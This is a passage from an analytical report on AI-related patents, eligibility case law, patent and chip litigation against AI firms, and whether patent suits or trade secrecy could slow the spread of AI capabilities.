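A chatbot built on a decoder-only model seems to have all four. The claim doesn't specify how the queries and keys must be compared, so using a different formula from the paper's would not avoid it. A later claim in the same patent adds attention to an encoder's output, and courts usually infer from such an addition that the main claim doesn't require it.

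A defendant could still argue that claim 1 is too broad. The patent's summary describes a system with an encoder, and two later claims refer to "the encoded representations", which claim 1 never introduces. An applicant may claim only what the original application described. If the inventors described only models with encoders in 2017, a court could read claim 1 narrowly or invalidate it.

A separate Google patent family avoids that argument. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that joins the input to the output so far, passes the combined sequence through layers of masked self-attention, scores the possible next tokens and picks one. In a masked layer, each position can draw only on earlier ones. Nearly every chatbot generates text this way. Google first applied for a patent on this method in October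 2017, eight months before OpenAI published its first GPT model, so OpenAI's work can't be used to show that the idea was already known.

Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) obtained a patent under the same title in January 2024, and Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot* lists another from 2025. Examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before granting a patent, so these patents may cover less than the 2020 application did. Google has also kept the original family open with a further application, filed in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024). While that application is pending, Google can write new claims with competitors' current products in mind. Both families should last until about 2038.

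### Whether courts would treat AI inventions as patentable

Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Courts apply the exceptions for abstract ideas and laws of nature using a two-step test that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to one of those exceptions. If it is, the judge asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept that makes it significantly more than the exception itself, and running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not qualify.

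Machine learning is awkward for this test because a model is, in a sense, a large mathematical formula. The appeals court for patent cases first directly considered how the test applies to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox*, decided on April 18, 2025. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox for infringing its patents on using machine learning to schedule events and to create network maps, which determine which programs a broadcaster's stations show.

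According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the trial court applied *Alice* and found that producing schedules and maps with known mathematical techniques was an abstract idea. It found no inventive concept because the patents added only generic machine learning and conventional computers. The court refused to let Recentive amend its complaint because no amendment would have helped, and the appeals court agreed.

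The case restricts AI patents but does not ban them. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025), a patent fails if it applies generic machine learning in a particular setting without claiming a specific way to improve the machine learning itself. Being the first to use a standard model for television schedules is therefore not enough, though a better way of training the model might be.

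Recentive objected that the court had confused eligibility with the separate tests of novelty and obviousness. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that the company asked the appeals court to rehear the case, then asked the Supreme Court whether applications of machine learning to new kinds of data were "categorically ineligible". The Supreme Court's docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025), shows that the justices declined on December 8, 2025 to hear the case. The appeals court's ruling therefore binds every US trial court unless the full appeals court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it, though the refusal does not mean the justices endorsed it.

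The patent office has moved the other way. In September 2025 a review panel led by its director decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on a new task without making it worse at earlier ones. The office's appeal board had rejected the method as an abstract idea, and the panel reversed that finding because the method improved how the model itself worked. The application still failed for obviousness, which the panel considered a better ground for rejecting weak patents. *US Supreme Court won't review Recentive, as USPTO formalizes Desjardins* (Ritti, 2025) reports that the office moved to write this looser approach into its rules for examiners days before the Supreme Court declined to review *Recentive*.

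*Desjardins* and *Recentive* can coexist, since both depend on whether the invention improves the model. But *Desjardins* binds only the patent office. If examiners read "improvement" more generously than judges do, the office will grant AI patents that courts would later strike down. Such patents can still deter a start-up that can't afford a trial.

*Recentive* mostly threatens patents on uses of AI, which matter to firms selling AI for logistics or medicine. It poses much less of a threat to patents on architectures and training methods, which matter most to developers of frontier models. Google's transformer claims are closer to the invention in *Desjardins* than to the television scheduling in *Recentive*. A defendant could still challenge them by arguing that self-attention is pure mathematics, but *Recentive* alone wouldn't defeat them.

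### What was already public

Examiners and courts compare an eligible invention with the prior art, which is everything public before the inventor filed, to judge whether it is new and not obvious. AI has a great deal of prior art because researchers have published freely for decades, often within weeks of getting a result. A commenter in *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used neural networks in 2000 to predict the next word. Nobody could now patent that general idea, though they could patent particular ways of doing it.

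Courts have long refused to allow patent claims that cover a result no matter how it is achieved. In 1853 the Supreme Court rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electric current for printing at a distance, including methods he had not invented. Scaling is similarly hard to patent. Much of the progress at the frontier has come from training larger models on more chips for longer. A company can patent a particular chip, but it cannot patent the use of more chips.

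Prior art threatens the transformer patents less than one might expect. The examiner of the 2020 patent listed six earlier papers, including a 2016 paper on machine reading and a February 2017 paper on attention in language models. Both used forms of attention over earlier words in the same text, but the examiner considered them and still granted the patent. In court, a challenger must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, and judges and juries tend to give less weight to papers that an examiner has already seen. The challenger would have a better chance before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where it only has to show that the patent is more likely than not invalid. A paper that the examiner missed would improve its chances further.

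Google's publications also stop others from patenting the same ideas. Once the transformer paper was public, no later applicant could claim the basic design. Companies sometimes publish for this reason. *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, 2019) describes a transformer whose attention covers only a fixed window of nearby words. It appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where owners publish inventions to keep anyone from patenting them.

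This protection weakens as the leading laboratories publish less. A training method a company keeps secret generally doesn't count as prior art against a rival who independently invents it and files for a patent. US law gives the company a defense if it had used the method commercially for at least a year before the rival filed, but the rival still gets the patent and can assert it against everyone else. Patents on methods developed since about 2022 may therefore be harder to invalidate than patents on earlier transformer-era ideas.

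### How many patents could block a developer

Most of the 435,000 families apply in only one country. Of the 37,808 generative AI families from 2025, 3,297, or about 9%, covered two or more jurisdictions. These are usually the inventions that owners consider most valuable, since each extra country costs money. Some recent applications will be extended to other countries later. A family that binds a developer in the United States will usually come from American inventors or be one of those international families. The two groups add up to about 7,700 families, a fifth of the year's total, but the real number is smaller because some families belong to both. Some of those will never become patents, and most will cover uses or variants that a given developer can avoid.

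Developers in China, by contrast, are subject at home to the world's largest collection of generative AI patents, held by Tencent, Baidu, an electricity utility and dozens of universities. These patents haven't stopped Chinese companies from releasing many of the strongest open-weight models, within months of their closed competitors. But we can't infer much from this about what would happen if the owners began to sue.

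Ownership of AI patents as a whole is scattered enough for a thicket, but the patents that a language model developer can't avoid are probably much less scattered. IBM, the largest holder in the data from Santarlasci and colleagues, has about 2.2% of AI patents, so Ziedonis's index of scattered ownership must be at least 0.97 for the whole field. That is well above the 0.75 at which chipmakers with expensive factories began to stockpile patents. Her index covered only the patents that each firm's own inventions built on, however, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

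Patents on frontier AI therefore resemble phone patents in some ways and drug patents in others. As with phones, thousands of owners hold them, but most cover features or uses that a developer can drop or change in software. One company may still control the core technology, as with a drug, because a rival can't easily build a competitive language model without self-attention. If Google's later claims are valid and as broad as they look, they apply to almost every major developer. If they aren't, a developer of language models faces many patents it can avoid and few that could stop it.

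## Whether patent suits could slow the spread of AI capabilities

In principle, a patent owner could slow the spread of AI by suing the developers that use its invention and asking a judge to make them stop. The idea appeals to some people who want AI to advance more slowly, because it needs no new law. But seven things have to be true for it to work:

1. Someone owns a valid patent that frontier models can't avoid.
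2. The owner can show that a developer uses the invention inside a closed data center.
3. The owner wants the use to stop and won't settle for money.
4. A court is willing to order a stop.
5. The order reaches the developers and copies that matter, including those abroad.
6. Engineers can't change the product to avoid the patent at a reasonable cost.
7. The order arrives before the capability has spread anyway.

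If each of the seven conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. Recent patent lawsuits against AI and chip companies give some evidence on most of the conditions.

### The suits over AI models

Google doesn't appear to have asserted its transformer patents against a rival in court. The plaintiffs so far are universities, individuals and small companies that don't sell chatbots.

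The broadest claims come from Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies, a little-known Texas company that sued OpenAI and Anthropic in federal court in Delaware on November 12, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that the case against Anthropic concerns the use of attention in training. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is a longer analysis that ChatGPT-6 wrote from the two complaints, so its details need some caution. According to that analysis, Flinn asserts the same five patents in both cases, with 1,080 claims between them. The patent office granted all five in 2025, on applications dating back to August 2015 and January 2016. Flinn alleges that the transformer design itself infringes, as do reasoning, memory, document retrieval, coding agents and image processing. Both cases are at the earliest stage.

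Flinn's applications are older than Google's first transformer application of May 2017. If the patents keep their early dates, the transformer paper is not prior art against them. But researchers had already published neural networks with attention in 2014, and by the time Flinn's claims issued, the industry knew how chatbots worked. Flinn will have to show that its original applications described what the claims now cover. If they didn't, the claims are invalid, or they lose the early date and the transformer paper becomes prior art.

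Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in the Eastern District of Texas on August 31, 2026. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports that the company asserts five patents and wants royalties and an injunction. It is probably connected to the plaintiff in the Flinn suits. Patent Leaderboard's *Steven Dennis Flinn* lists Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, who also invented the technology in the Flinn suits, as the inventors of one of the Many Worlds 2T patents. Patexia's *Iterative Attention-based Neural Network Training and Processing* (2024) also lists ManyWorlds Inc. as the owner of a patent application by the pair on attention. No public source identifies the owners of the two plaintiffs, so common ownership is only an inference. If that inference is correct, OpenAI faces one family of inventions in two courts, which is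 less of a thicket than patents from two unrelated owners would be.

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in Delaware in July 2026 over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. It wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement, according to Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026). The complaint describes the field partly as neuromorphic computing, which usually means hardware or networks that imitate how neurons fire. Transformers don't work that way, so the university may have trouble showing that Claude does what the patents describe.

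GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists Anthropic among six AI companies that an individual sued in a single case in October 2025, although Reuters said the Tennessee case was thought to be the first patent suit against Anthropic. Another small plaintiff, MITII, sued OpenAI in January 2026. That case ended 119 days later, according to PatSnap, with a dismissal that bars MITII from bringing the same claims again.

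Several of these patents may also fail the eligibility test for abstract ideas. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for patents threw out a machine-learning patent from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which had accused Amazon of infringing it with its Echo speakers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports the trial judge's finding that the patent described a desired result but no specific way to reach it. Claims on what a chatbot does for its user, such as remembering earlier conversations, are more vulnerable to this objection than claims on how a network layer computes attention.

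### Seeing inside a data center

A patent owner cannot check a model that runs on the developer's own servers for infringement the way it can check a phone, by buying one and taking it apart. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish little about how they build their models.

A patent owner must investigate before suing, and its complaint must contain enough facts to make infringement plausible, but it doesn't need complete proof. If the case survives the defendant's first attempt to have it dismissed, the owner's experts can usually examine source code and internal documents under a confidentiality order. The difficulty is finding enough evidence from outside to reach that stage.

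So far, plaintiffs have relied on what the companies tell their customers. Many Worlds 2T based its complaint on features that OpenAI documents publicly. Flinn points to the companies' statements that at least some of their models are transformers, and to Claude's extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. According to an analysis by ChatGPT-6, the commercial significance of Flinn's allegations exceeds the strength of the visible evidence. This isn't a neutral opinion, because OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of the defendants. But public statements that a model is a transformer do leave most of a detailed patent claim unproven.

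The parts of an AI system that outsiders can detect are often the easiest to replace. Anyone can see that a chatbot searches a customer's files before it answers, but the developer can rewrite that feature. A secret training method may be much harder to replace but may leave no trace in the finished model that an outsider could recognize.

Infringement is easiest to prove against open-weight developers. Anyone who downloads their models can read the architecture, and some developers, such as DeepSeek, have also published papers on their training methods. Patent enforcement could therefore fall more heavily on companies that share their work than on those that keep it secret.

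### Owners who would rather be paid

Patent owners who make no AI products earn nothing when a court shuts a product down, so they benefit mainly from the threat of a shutdown. They request an injunction in many of the suits, but they may not want it to last.

Xockets, a Texas company, was unusually open about why it tried to block the launch of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Robert Cote, a member of its board, as saying "We seek a portion of that benefit", meaning the revenue from the chips. Cote said an injunction would give the company time to negotiate a license or sell itself.

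Settlements are consistent with this. The German supercomputer company ParTec, which has sued several technology companies over AI hardware, settled its American suit against Microsoft before trial, according to ip fray's *ParTec expands supercomputer patent enforcement campaign*.

Rival developers might want to use patents to stop each other, and Google is the most obvious candidate to try. But Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. If it sued OpenAI, it could expect countersuits from Microsoft, which owns a large share of OpenAI and thousands of AI patents. Suing most of its competitors over the basic design of language models would also invite antitrust complaints. These are good reasons for Google to hold off on suing, although they could weaken if it fell far behind.

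### What courts will order

American courts stopped granting injunctions automatically after *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006. MercExchange owned a patent on a way of selling goods online, and a jury found that eBay infringed it. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents. The appeals court reversed that decision under its general rule in favor of injunctions. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and said that an owner must show four things:

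- it has suffered an injury that the court can't undo
- money would not make up for that injury
- an injunction is fair, given the hardship it would cause each side
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The justices wrote that a university researcher or an independent inventor who reasonably prefers licensing to manufacturing might still pass the test, which helps plaintiffs such as Tennessee. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a separate opinion that three other justices joined, warned that some firms use the threat of an injunction to extract excessive fees, especially when the patent covers one small part of a product.

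Lower courts have mostly followed Kennedy's warning. The law professor Christopher Seaman studied contested injunction requests from 2006 to 2013 and found that courts granted injunctions to 16% of non-practicing entities and 80% of other patent owners. An owner who is denied an injunction can still collect damages, and the court may set a royalty for future use.

Since 2025 the US government has argued for a less restrictive approach to injunctions. The Justice Department and the patent office have filed joint statements in several cases, including one that the memory company Radian brought against Samsung. Radian's law firm, Mintz (2025), argued in that case that courts may not discriminate against owners who don't use their patents, and that infringers have less reason to settle when they risk only money. The government takes the narrower position that non-practicing entities may be entitled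 to an injunction, depending on the facts.

That position had little effect in the best test so far. Collision Communications, a non-practicing entity, won a $445 million verdict against Samsung in 2025 and asked Texas judge Rodney Gilstrap for a permanent injunction. Gilstrap refused in May 2026, according to ip fray's *Judge Gilstrap denies injunction against Samsung, but accepts NPE's "design-win" argument* (2026). He accepted that Collision had suffered an injury that money couldn't repair, but ruled against the company on hardship and the public interest. His finding on injury could still make it easier for companies without products to meet half of the test for an injunction.

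Hardship and the public interest would be even greater problems for a patent holder trying to shut down a major AI model. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many businesses depend on it. A judge would probably order OpenAI to pay, or limit the injunction to a single feature.

A preliminary injunction takes effect before trial but is harder to get. The patent owner must show that it will probably win, and normally must post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In 2012 Apple had to post $95.6 million to block one Samsung phone, the Galaxy Nexus. A bond for a leading AI model could be many times larger, more than a small patent company could easily raise.

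Some other courts grant injunctions more readily. German judges generally grant one once they find infringement, and so does the Unified Patent Court, whose orders can cover 18 European Union countries. A developer that lost in the Unified Patent Court might have to withdraw a feature from much of Europe while still offering it elsewhere.

### Where an order stops

A US patent covers only what happens in the United States, but a developer may train a model in one country, run it in another and sell it to customers in a third.

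The closest precedent is a suit by NTP, a patent-holding company, against BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion (RIM), which routed its American customers' email through a relay in Canada. In 2005 the appeals court ruled that RIM's customers could infringe NTP's claims to a system, because they controlled and benefited from the system in the United States, but did not infringe its claims to a method, because one step took place in Canada. RIM paid $612.5 million to settle in 2006.

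By the same reasoning, a foreign company that offers a chatbot to Americans might infringe a system claim, such as the broad one in Google's 2020 transformer patent. A claim to a training method would not apply if the training took place abroad. US law also forbids importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but courts have limited that rule to physical goods. A model's trained parameters are information, so a developer could probably train abroad and bring the model into the United States without infringing.

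In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that Microsoft did not infringe a US patent by sending a master copy of Windows to overseas manufacturers, who made their own copies. An American developer that releases open weights for foreigners to download could make a similar argument.

Chinese developers face American courts mainly through their American business. A patent owner could sue a cloud company that hosts a Chinese open-weight model in the United States, or a company that runs one there. An injunction binds only the defendants and those who knowingly act with them, so the owner would have to find and sue other users separately. The owner also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Successful suits could still make cheap Chinese models harder for American businesses to use, because large hosts would remove them. They would not stop Chinese companies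 from building new models unless the owner also held Chinese patents and a Chinese court enforced them.

Patent owners have mostly sued the leading American AI companies, whose money makes them the best targets. If a court stopped OpenAI from using a method that DeepSeek could still use in China, it would slow progress at the frontier and help DeepSeek catch up.

The US government can also use any patented invention without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation, in the Court of Federal Claims, and can't get an injunction. The rule also covers contractors that use an invention for the government with its authorization or consent, so a patent owner could not stop a laboratory from building a model for the Pentagon with such approval. It does not cover the laboratory's ordinary sales to the public.

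The government tends to intervene when a patent dispute threatens something it needs. While NTP was seeking to shut down BlackBerry, the Justice Department asked the court to ensure that federal employees kept their service. In 1917, as the United States entered the First World War, the government pressed aircraft makers to pool their patents, which ended a long fight between the Wright and Curtiss companies. Officials who regard AI as a matter of national security would have similar reasons to act.

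### Changing the product

In 2007 i4i, a small Canadian software company, sued Microsoft for patent infringement over the way Word handled custom XML, a format for structured documents. In 2009 i4i won $200 million and an injunction against selling copies of Word with the feature. The injunction took effect in January 2010, and Microsoft kept selling Word without the feature.

An AI developer could probably respond to most of the current suits by replacing the disputed technology. Retrieval, memory and personalization are ordinary software around the model, and engineers can often rebuild them in weeks. Replacing a training method is more expensive because the company may have to train its next model differently, but an existing model can stay in service if the patent covers only the training.

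Self-attention is the hardest patented technique to avoid. Researchers have built language models that use other mechanisms, such as state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, but many of the strongest still include some attention layers. Google's broad claim requires only one layer of masked self-attention, so it would still cover a model that used attention sparingly. A developer who had to remove self-attention entirely would need to retrain from scratch and would probably end up with a weaker model, at least at first.

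### Thirty months against three

Open-weight developers can catch up with the leading models long before a patent suit typically reaches trial. The consulting firm PwC, which surveyed American patent litigation through the 2010s, put the median wait from complaint to trial at roughly two and a half years. An open-weight model currently matches the best public closed model in about three months, roughly a tenth of that time.

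After a verdict, the patent owner has to wait for a ruling on an injunction, which took about seven months in the Collision case, and probably for an appeal. If a developer invents a method today, the patent office also needs about two years to examine the application, so a trial would come about four and a half years after the invention, or 18 times the current lag.

Individual cases can take even longer. Rensselaer sued Amazon in 2018 and lost its final appeal eight years later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Loses Bid to Upend $30.5 Million Cloud-Tech Patent Award* (2026) describes a case that the patent owner, Acceleration Bay, won against Amazon's cloud business. The patents had expired by the time the judge upheld the verdict in March 2026, so an injunction was no longer possible.

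Delay matters less when the invention stays in use. Developers have built on self-attention since 2017, and Google's patents on it should last until about 2038, so an order in 2029 could still affect every language model then on sale. The same is true of Flinn's patents if they are valid and cover what Flinn says they do. But by 2029 the capabilities of today's models will have spread, so an order could affect only the spread of later capabilities.

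For software as a whole, the evidence is strongest for the first condition. A few patents may cover every current language model, and their owners can probably gather enough evidence to sue. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker, because most owners want money, American courts prefer awarding damages to issuing injunctions, and much of the competition is outside those courts' reach.

### Chips as a target

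Patent suits over chips avoid some of these problems. A patent owner can buy a chip and take it apart to check for infringement. Customs officers can stop infringing chips at the border, and a manufacturer may need a year or more to redesign one. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI accelerators in 2024, so one successful suit against it could affect most developers.

MIT has filed three patent suits against cloud companies since May 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. In *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026), the patent litigator Christian Hurt predicts a wave of cases over AI and data centers, like the one over dot-com patents after the internet boom. Patent lawyers stand to gain from such a wave, but the number of cases is already rising. Federal disputes over DRAM, the type of memory that AI chips use, increased by 119% in 2025.

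| Plaintiff and defendants | Technology | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Xockets against Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | Processors that move data between servers | ITC opened a case in June 2026; Texas judge paused an earlier suit in July |
| ParTec against Nvidia | Supercomputers | European court found no infringement of one patent in March 2026; ParTec announced an appeal |
| Adeia against AMD | Bonding layers of a chip together | Suit filed in November 2025 |
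| Vicor against Delta and others | Power converters for computers | ITC complaint filed in January 2026 |
| MonolithIC 3D against Nvidia | High-bandwidth memory | Suit filed in March 2026 |
| MIT against Microsoft and Amazon | Chip security and a data-center accelerator | Third suit reported in December 2026 |

Some of these patents have little to do with AI itself, as MIT's suits against Microsoft show. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Accuses Microsoft of Patent Infringement for Cloud Services* (2026) reports that the suit filed in May concerns a technology that gives each chip a unique, tamper-resistant identity. The newest suit concerns Adams Bridge, an open-source cryptography accelerator that Microsoft uses in its data centers. Microsoft could still train and run AI models if it had to replace either technology.

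Xockets has made the most sustained attempt to stop sales of AI chips. Katten traces the dispute to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, after which Xockets says Nvidia began to use Xockets's inventions. Xockets asserts seven patents against Nvidia's servers, according to Kowatek's *Can Xockets Enjoin NVIDIA and Microsoft Post eBay?*, and accuses Nvidia and Microsoft of conspiring to keep the price of its patents down. It wanted an injunction before Blackwell went on sale, but Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

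MLex's *Effects of injunction against Nvidia, Microsoft, RPX in US antitrust case* reports that the Texas judge questioned whether a preliminary injunction could itself harm competition. RPX, the third defendant, buys patents for companies that want protection from lawsuits. The judge later put the case on hold while the US International Trade Commission (ITC) considers the same patents, according to MLex's *Xockets patent, antitrust suit against Microsoft, others stayed during USITC case* (2026).

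The ITC is the more serious threat to chip sales because it doesn't apply the *eBay* test. When it finds infringement, it normally bans imports unless the public interest weighs heavily against a ban. Xockets filed a complaint there in May 2026, seeking an import ban and orders against further sales (USITC, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that the agency also opened a case on MonolithIC 3D's complaint against memory chip makers in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Hit With Patent Suit Over GPU Products Used in AI Servers* (2026) reports that MonolithIC 3D separately accuses Nvidia of using its inventions in the high-bandwidth memory of Nvidia's AI processors. At the ITC's usual pace, decisions on both complaints are likely in late 2027.

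In February 2025 the ITC banned imports of certain power modules, and of computing systems containing them, from companies that Vicor, an American maker of power converters, had accused of patent infringement. That May, Nvidia and the server maker Quanta asked customs officials to decide whether some of their products fell under the order. Nvidia's sales kept growing rapidly in 2025, so the ban didn't cause a noticeable shortage of AI chips. Vicor filed another complaint in January 2026, covering power converters, circuit boards and computing systems (USITC, 2026).

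In Europe, ParTec asked the Unified Patent Court to bar Nvidia from distributing key GPU products in the countries its patent covers. The court's Munich division decided in March 2026 that Nvidia did not infringe, according to Klos (2026). The Unified Patent Court (2026) allowed Nvidia to challenge the patent only if it lost on infringement, so the judges did not rule on whether the patent was valid. ParTec has two more suits against Nvidia there and has since sued Lenovo, Google, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

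Chip patent owners seem to want the same thing as software patent owners. Brittain (2025), in *Adeia sues AMD for patent infringement over semiconductor technology*, reports that Adeia, which earns its money from licensing, wants damages and an order for AMD to stop infringing. PRIA's *ITC Closes Probe on Chips After Company Settlements* (2026) reports that another ITC case over chips, which involved Nvidia and Qualcomm, ended in May 2026 after a year because the companies settled. The US trade representative can also veto an import ban, and a ban on Nvidia's main products would be a strong candidate for a veto.

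Chips are therefore a better target than models, but mostly for a patent owner who wants to be paid. A ban that survived these obstacles could delay American data centers by months, until Nvidia redesigned the part or bought a license. It would not stop the same chips from going to data centers in Europe or Asia. Export controls slow Chinese developers more effectively because the government that imposes them isn't trying to collect a license fee.

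### Buying patents in order to refuse a license

People on online forums about AI risk and charitable giving have repeatedly proposed creating owners that would hold AI patents and refuse to license them. In one version, an inventor who thinks a technology is dangerous patents it first and then sues anyone who uses it. In another, a charity finances "activist patent trolls". Supporters compare the idea to environmentalists buying coal mines to keep the coal in the ground.

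American law doesn't rule out using patent suits to slow the spread of AI capabilities. Patent owners have no duty to use their inventions, and in 1908 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction for a company that had left its paper bag patent unused. Inventors also don't have to build an invention to patent it, as long as the application explains it well enough for a skilled person to build it. One contributor with a patent suggested that an activist could file on many plausible ideas without doing the research, to avoid advancing AI while trying to slow it.

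Under *eBay*, an activist owner could make the unusual argument that money can't repair its injury because it would never accept money. But it would have lost no sales, and it would have to convince a judge that stopping a popular product serves the public. Few judges seem likely to agree without support from the government.

Forum replies raised practical problems. A contributor who owns software patents pointed out that a patent matters only if others can't easily work around it and the owner can tell when they use it. The contributor added that owners can't tell when others use most safety-relevant methods. Another thought that patent trolls might put start-ups out of business while the largest companies survived. A third estimated that the owner would need hundreds of millions of dollars before the leading laboratories took it seriously, and noted that decades of patent trolls had not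 driven talented people out of the technology industry.

The most damaging objection to the proposal was that a campaign of lawsuits would push AI laboratories to defensively patent methods they now keep secret, which would make those methods public. The proposal's author conceded that this argument was enough to change their mind about using patents against catastrophic risks from AI. The history of chipmaking supports the objection, since chipmakers responded to stronger patent enforcement by filing on inventions they had never bothered to patent. Patent filings are published after 18 months, which would limit the damage in a field with a three-month lag, but they could still reveal basic methods that rivals hadn't found.

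*Leveraging IP for AI Governance*, published in *Science* in 2023 by Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner, makes a more modest proposal that would leave AI in general use but forbid harmful uses. It borrows from copyleft, a kind of open-source license that requires anyone who builds on a program to share the result on the same terms. Developers would release models and training data under a license with ethical conditions, which would also apply to anything others built from them. The developers would hand their enforcement rights to one trusted body, which would pursue violators the way a patent troll does.

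This solves the problem of motive, because the trusted body would exist to stop harmful uses. It could also act for thousands of developers who could not afford to sue. Some developers have already adopted part of the idea. Stability AI, for example, released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 under a license that forbids a list of harmful uses, but no central body enforces it.

The plan depends on developers volunteering, and the ones with the strongest models have little reason to give an outside body the right to sue over them. The body would also have power only over models and data that people want badly enough to accept its conditions. A user who intended harm would choose a free alternative of similar quality if one came without conditions. Someone who ignored the license would be hard to find, and might live in a country where the body could not sue effectively. The plan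 could make companies with a reputation and assets in the United States or Europe more careful about how they use AI, but it would have much less effect on criminals or hostile governments.

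## Trade secrets, copying of model outputs and copyright

AI developers protect most of their methods by keeping them secret. An inventor usually has to choose between secrecy and a patent, because a patent application makes the invention public.

### Why training methods stay secret

A trade secret has no fixed term and needs no examiner's approval, but it gives its owner much weaker protection than a patent. The Supreme Court wrote in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974) that patent law acts as a barrier while trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve". The owner can sue someone who took the information by theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. A rival who works out the same method independently may use it freely, and if that rival publishes it, the protection ends.

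A company loses the right to patent a secret process in the United States if it sells products made with that process for more than a year before applying. The appeals court for patents confirmed this in 2024 in *Celanese v. ITC*, a case about an artificial sweetener. A developer that sells access to a model trained by a secret method probably faces the same deadline for patenting the method.

If rivals have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret training method for themselves, the secret has a 73% chance of lasting three months, a 28% chance of lasting a year and an 8% chance of lasting two years. On average, the developer gets a head start of ten months. The patent office takes about two years to grant a patent, so the developer couldn't enforce one during that head start, but once granted it would bind every American rival for about 18 years. Patents therefore suit inventions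 that stay useful for years, such as self-attention, while secrecy suits training recipes that developers replace every few months and that outsiders can't see in use.

An American applicant who doesn't file abroad can ask the patent office to keep the application confidential until it grants the patent, and can withdraw the application with the secret intact if the examiner rejects it. An applicant who does this gives up patents in China and Europe.

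The economist Petra Moser found the same pattern among inventions shown at nineteenth-century world's fairs. Chemical inventors rarely patented until advances in chemistry, including the periodic table, made their products easier to copy, and then they patented much more. Chatbot users see a model's answers but learn little about its training, so today's developers are closer to the early chemists, whose products were hard to copy.

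AI developers have also become less willing to publish. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months. Stanford researchers who score developers on transparency gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed the criteria between the two years. DeepSeek, by contrast, published the training method for its R1 model in January 2025.

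Withholding details buys less time than one might expect, since OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1 and rivals soon matched it anyway.

### Two experiments with disclosure

Until 2000, the US patent office published applications only when it granted them, while European offices published them after 18 months. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 moved the United States to the 18-month rule for applications filed from November 29, 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, uses this change to measure the effects of disclosure by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions. European publication timing didn't change, so if an invention simply became more popular, both patents should have gained.

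The act brought disclosure forward by about two years for most American patents, which then received more citations, and sooner. Near-duplicate patents became rarer and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that firms wasted less money on duplicate inventions. Firms in fields where the patent office was slow had the most to learn from earlier publication. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with a 4% rise in research spending after the act. In a separate study of biomedical patents, Hegde and Hong Luo found that licensing deals were signed about ten months earlier.

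These gains are real but moderate, and they would be smaller in a field that moves as fast as AI. Patent data also can't show how many inventors responded to the new rule by not applying for patents.

Daniel Gross studied the opposite change, when the US patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications during the Second World War, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders stopped examination and forbade inventors to disclose their work or file abroad. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared fields and firms that received many orders with others that received few. Firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields and had not fully returned by 1960. The orders also held back commercial use and later inventions that built on the secret ones, but they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of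 public view.

Secrecy can slow diffusion if a government imposes it on everyone who knows the invention. AI companies have far less control over their staff, who regularly leave for competitors. Gross's result is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a government classified AI research than to what happens when a company stops publishing.

### Suits over stolen secrets

California, home to most of the leading American AI laboratories, has refused to enforce non-compete agreements since 1872. When an engineer leaves for a rival, the laboratory can therefore object only to what the engineer takes, such as trade secrets.

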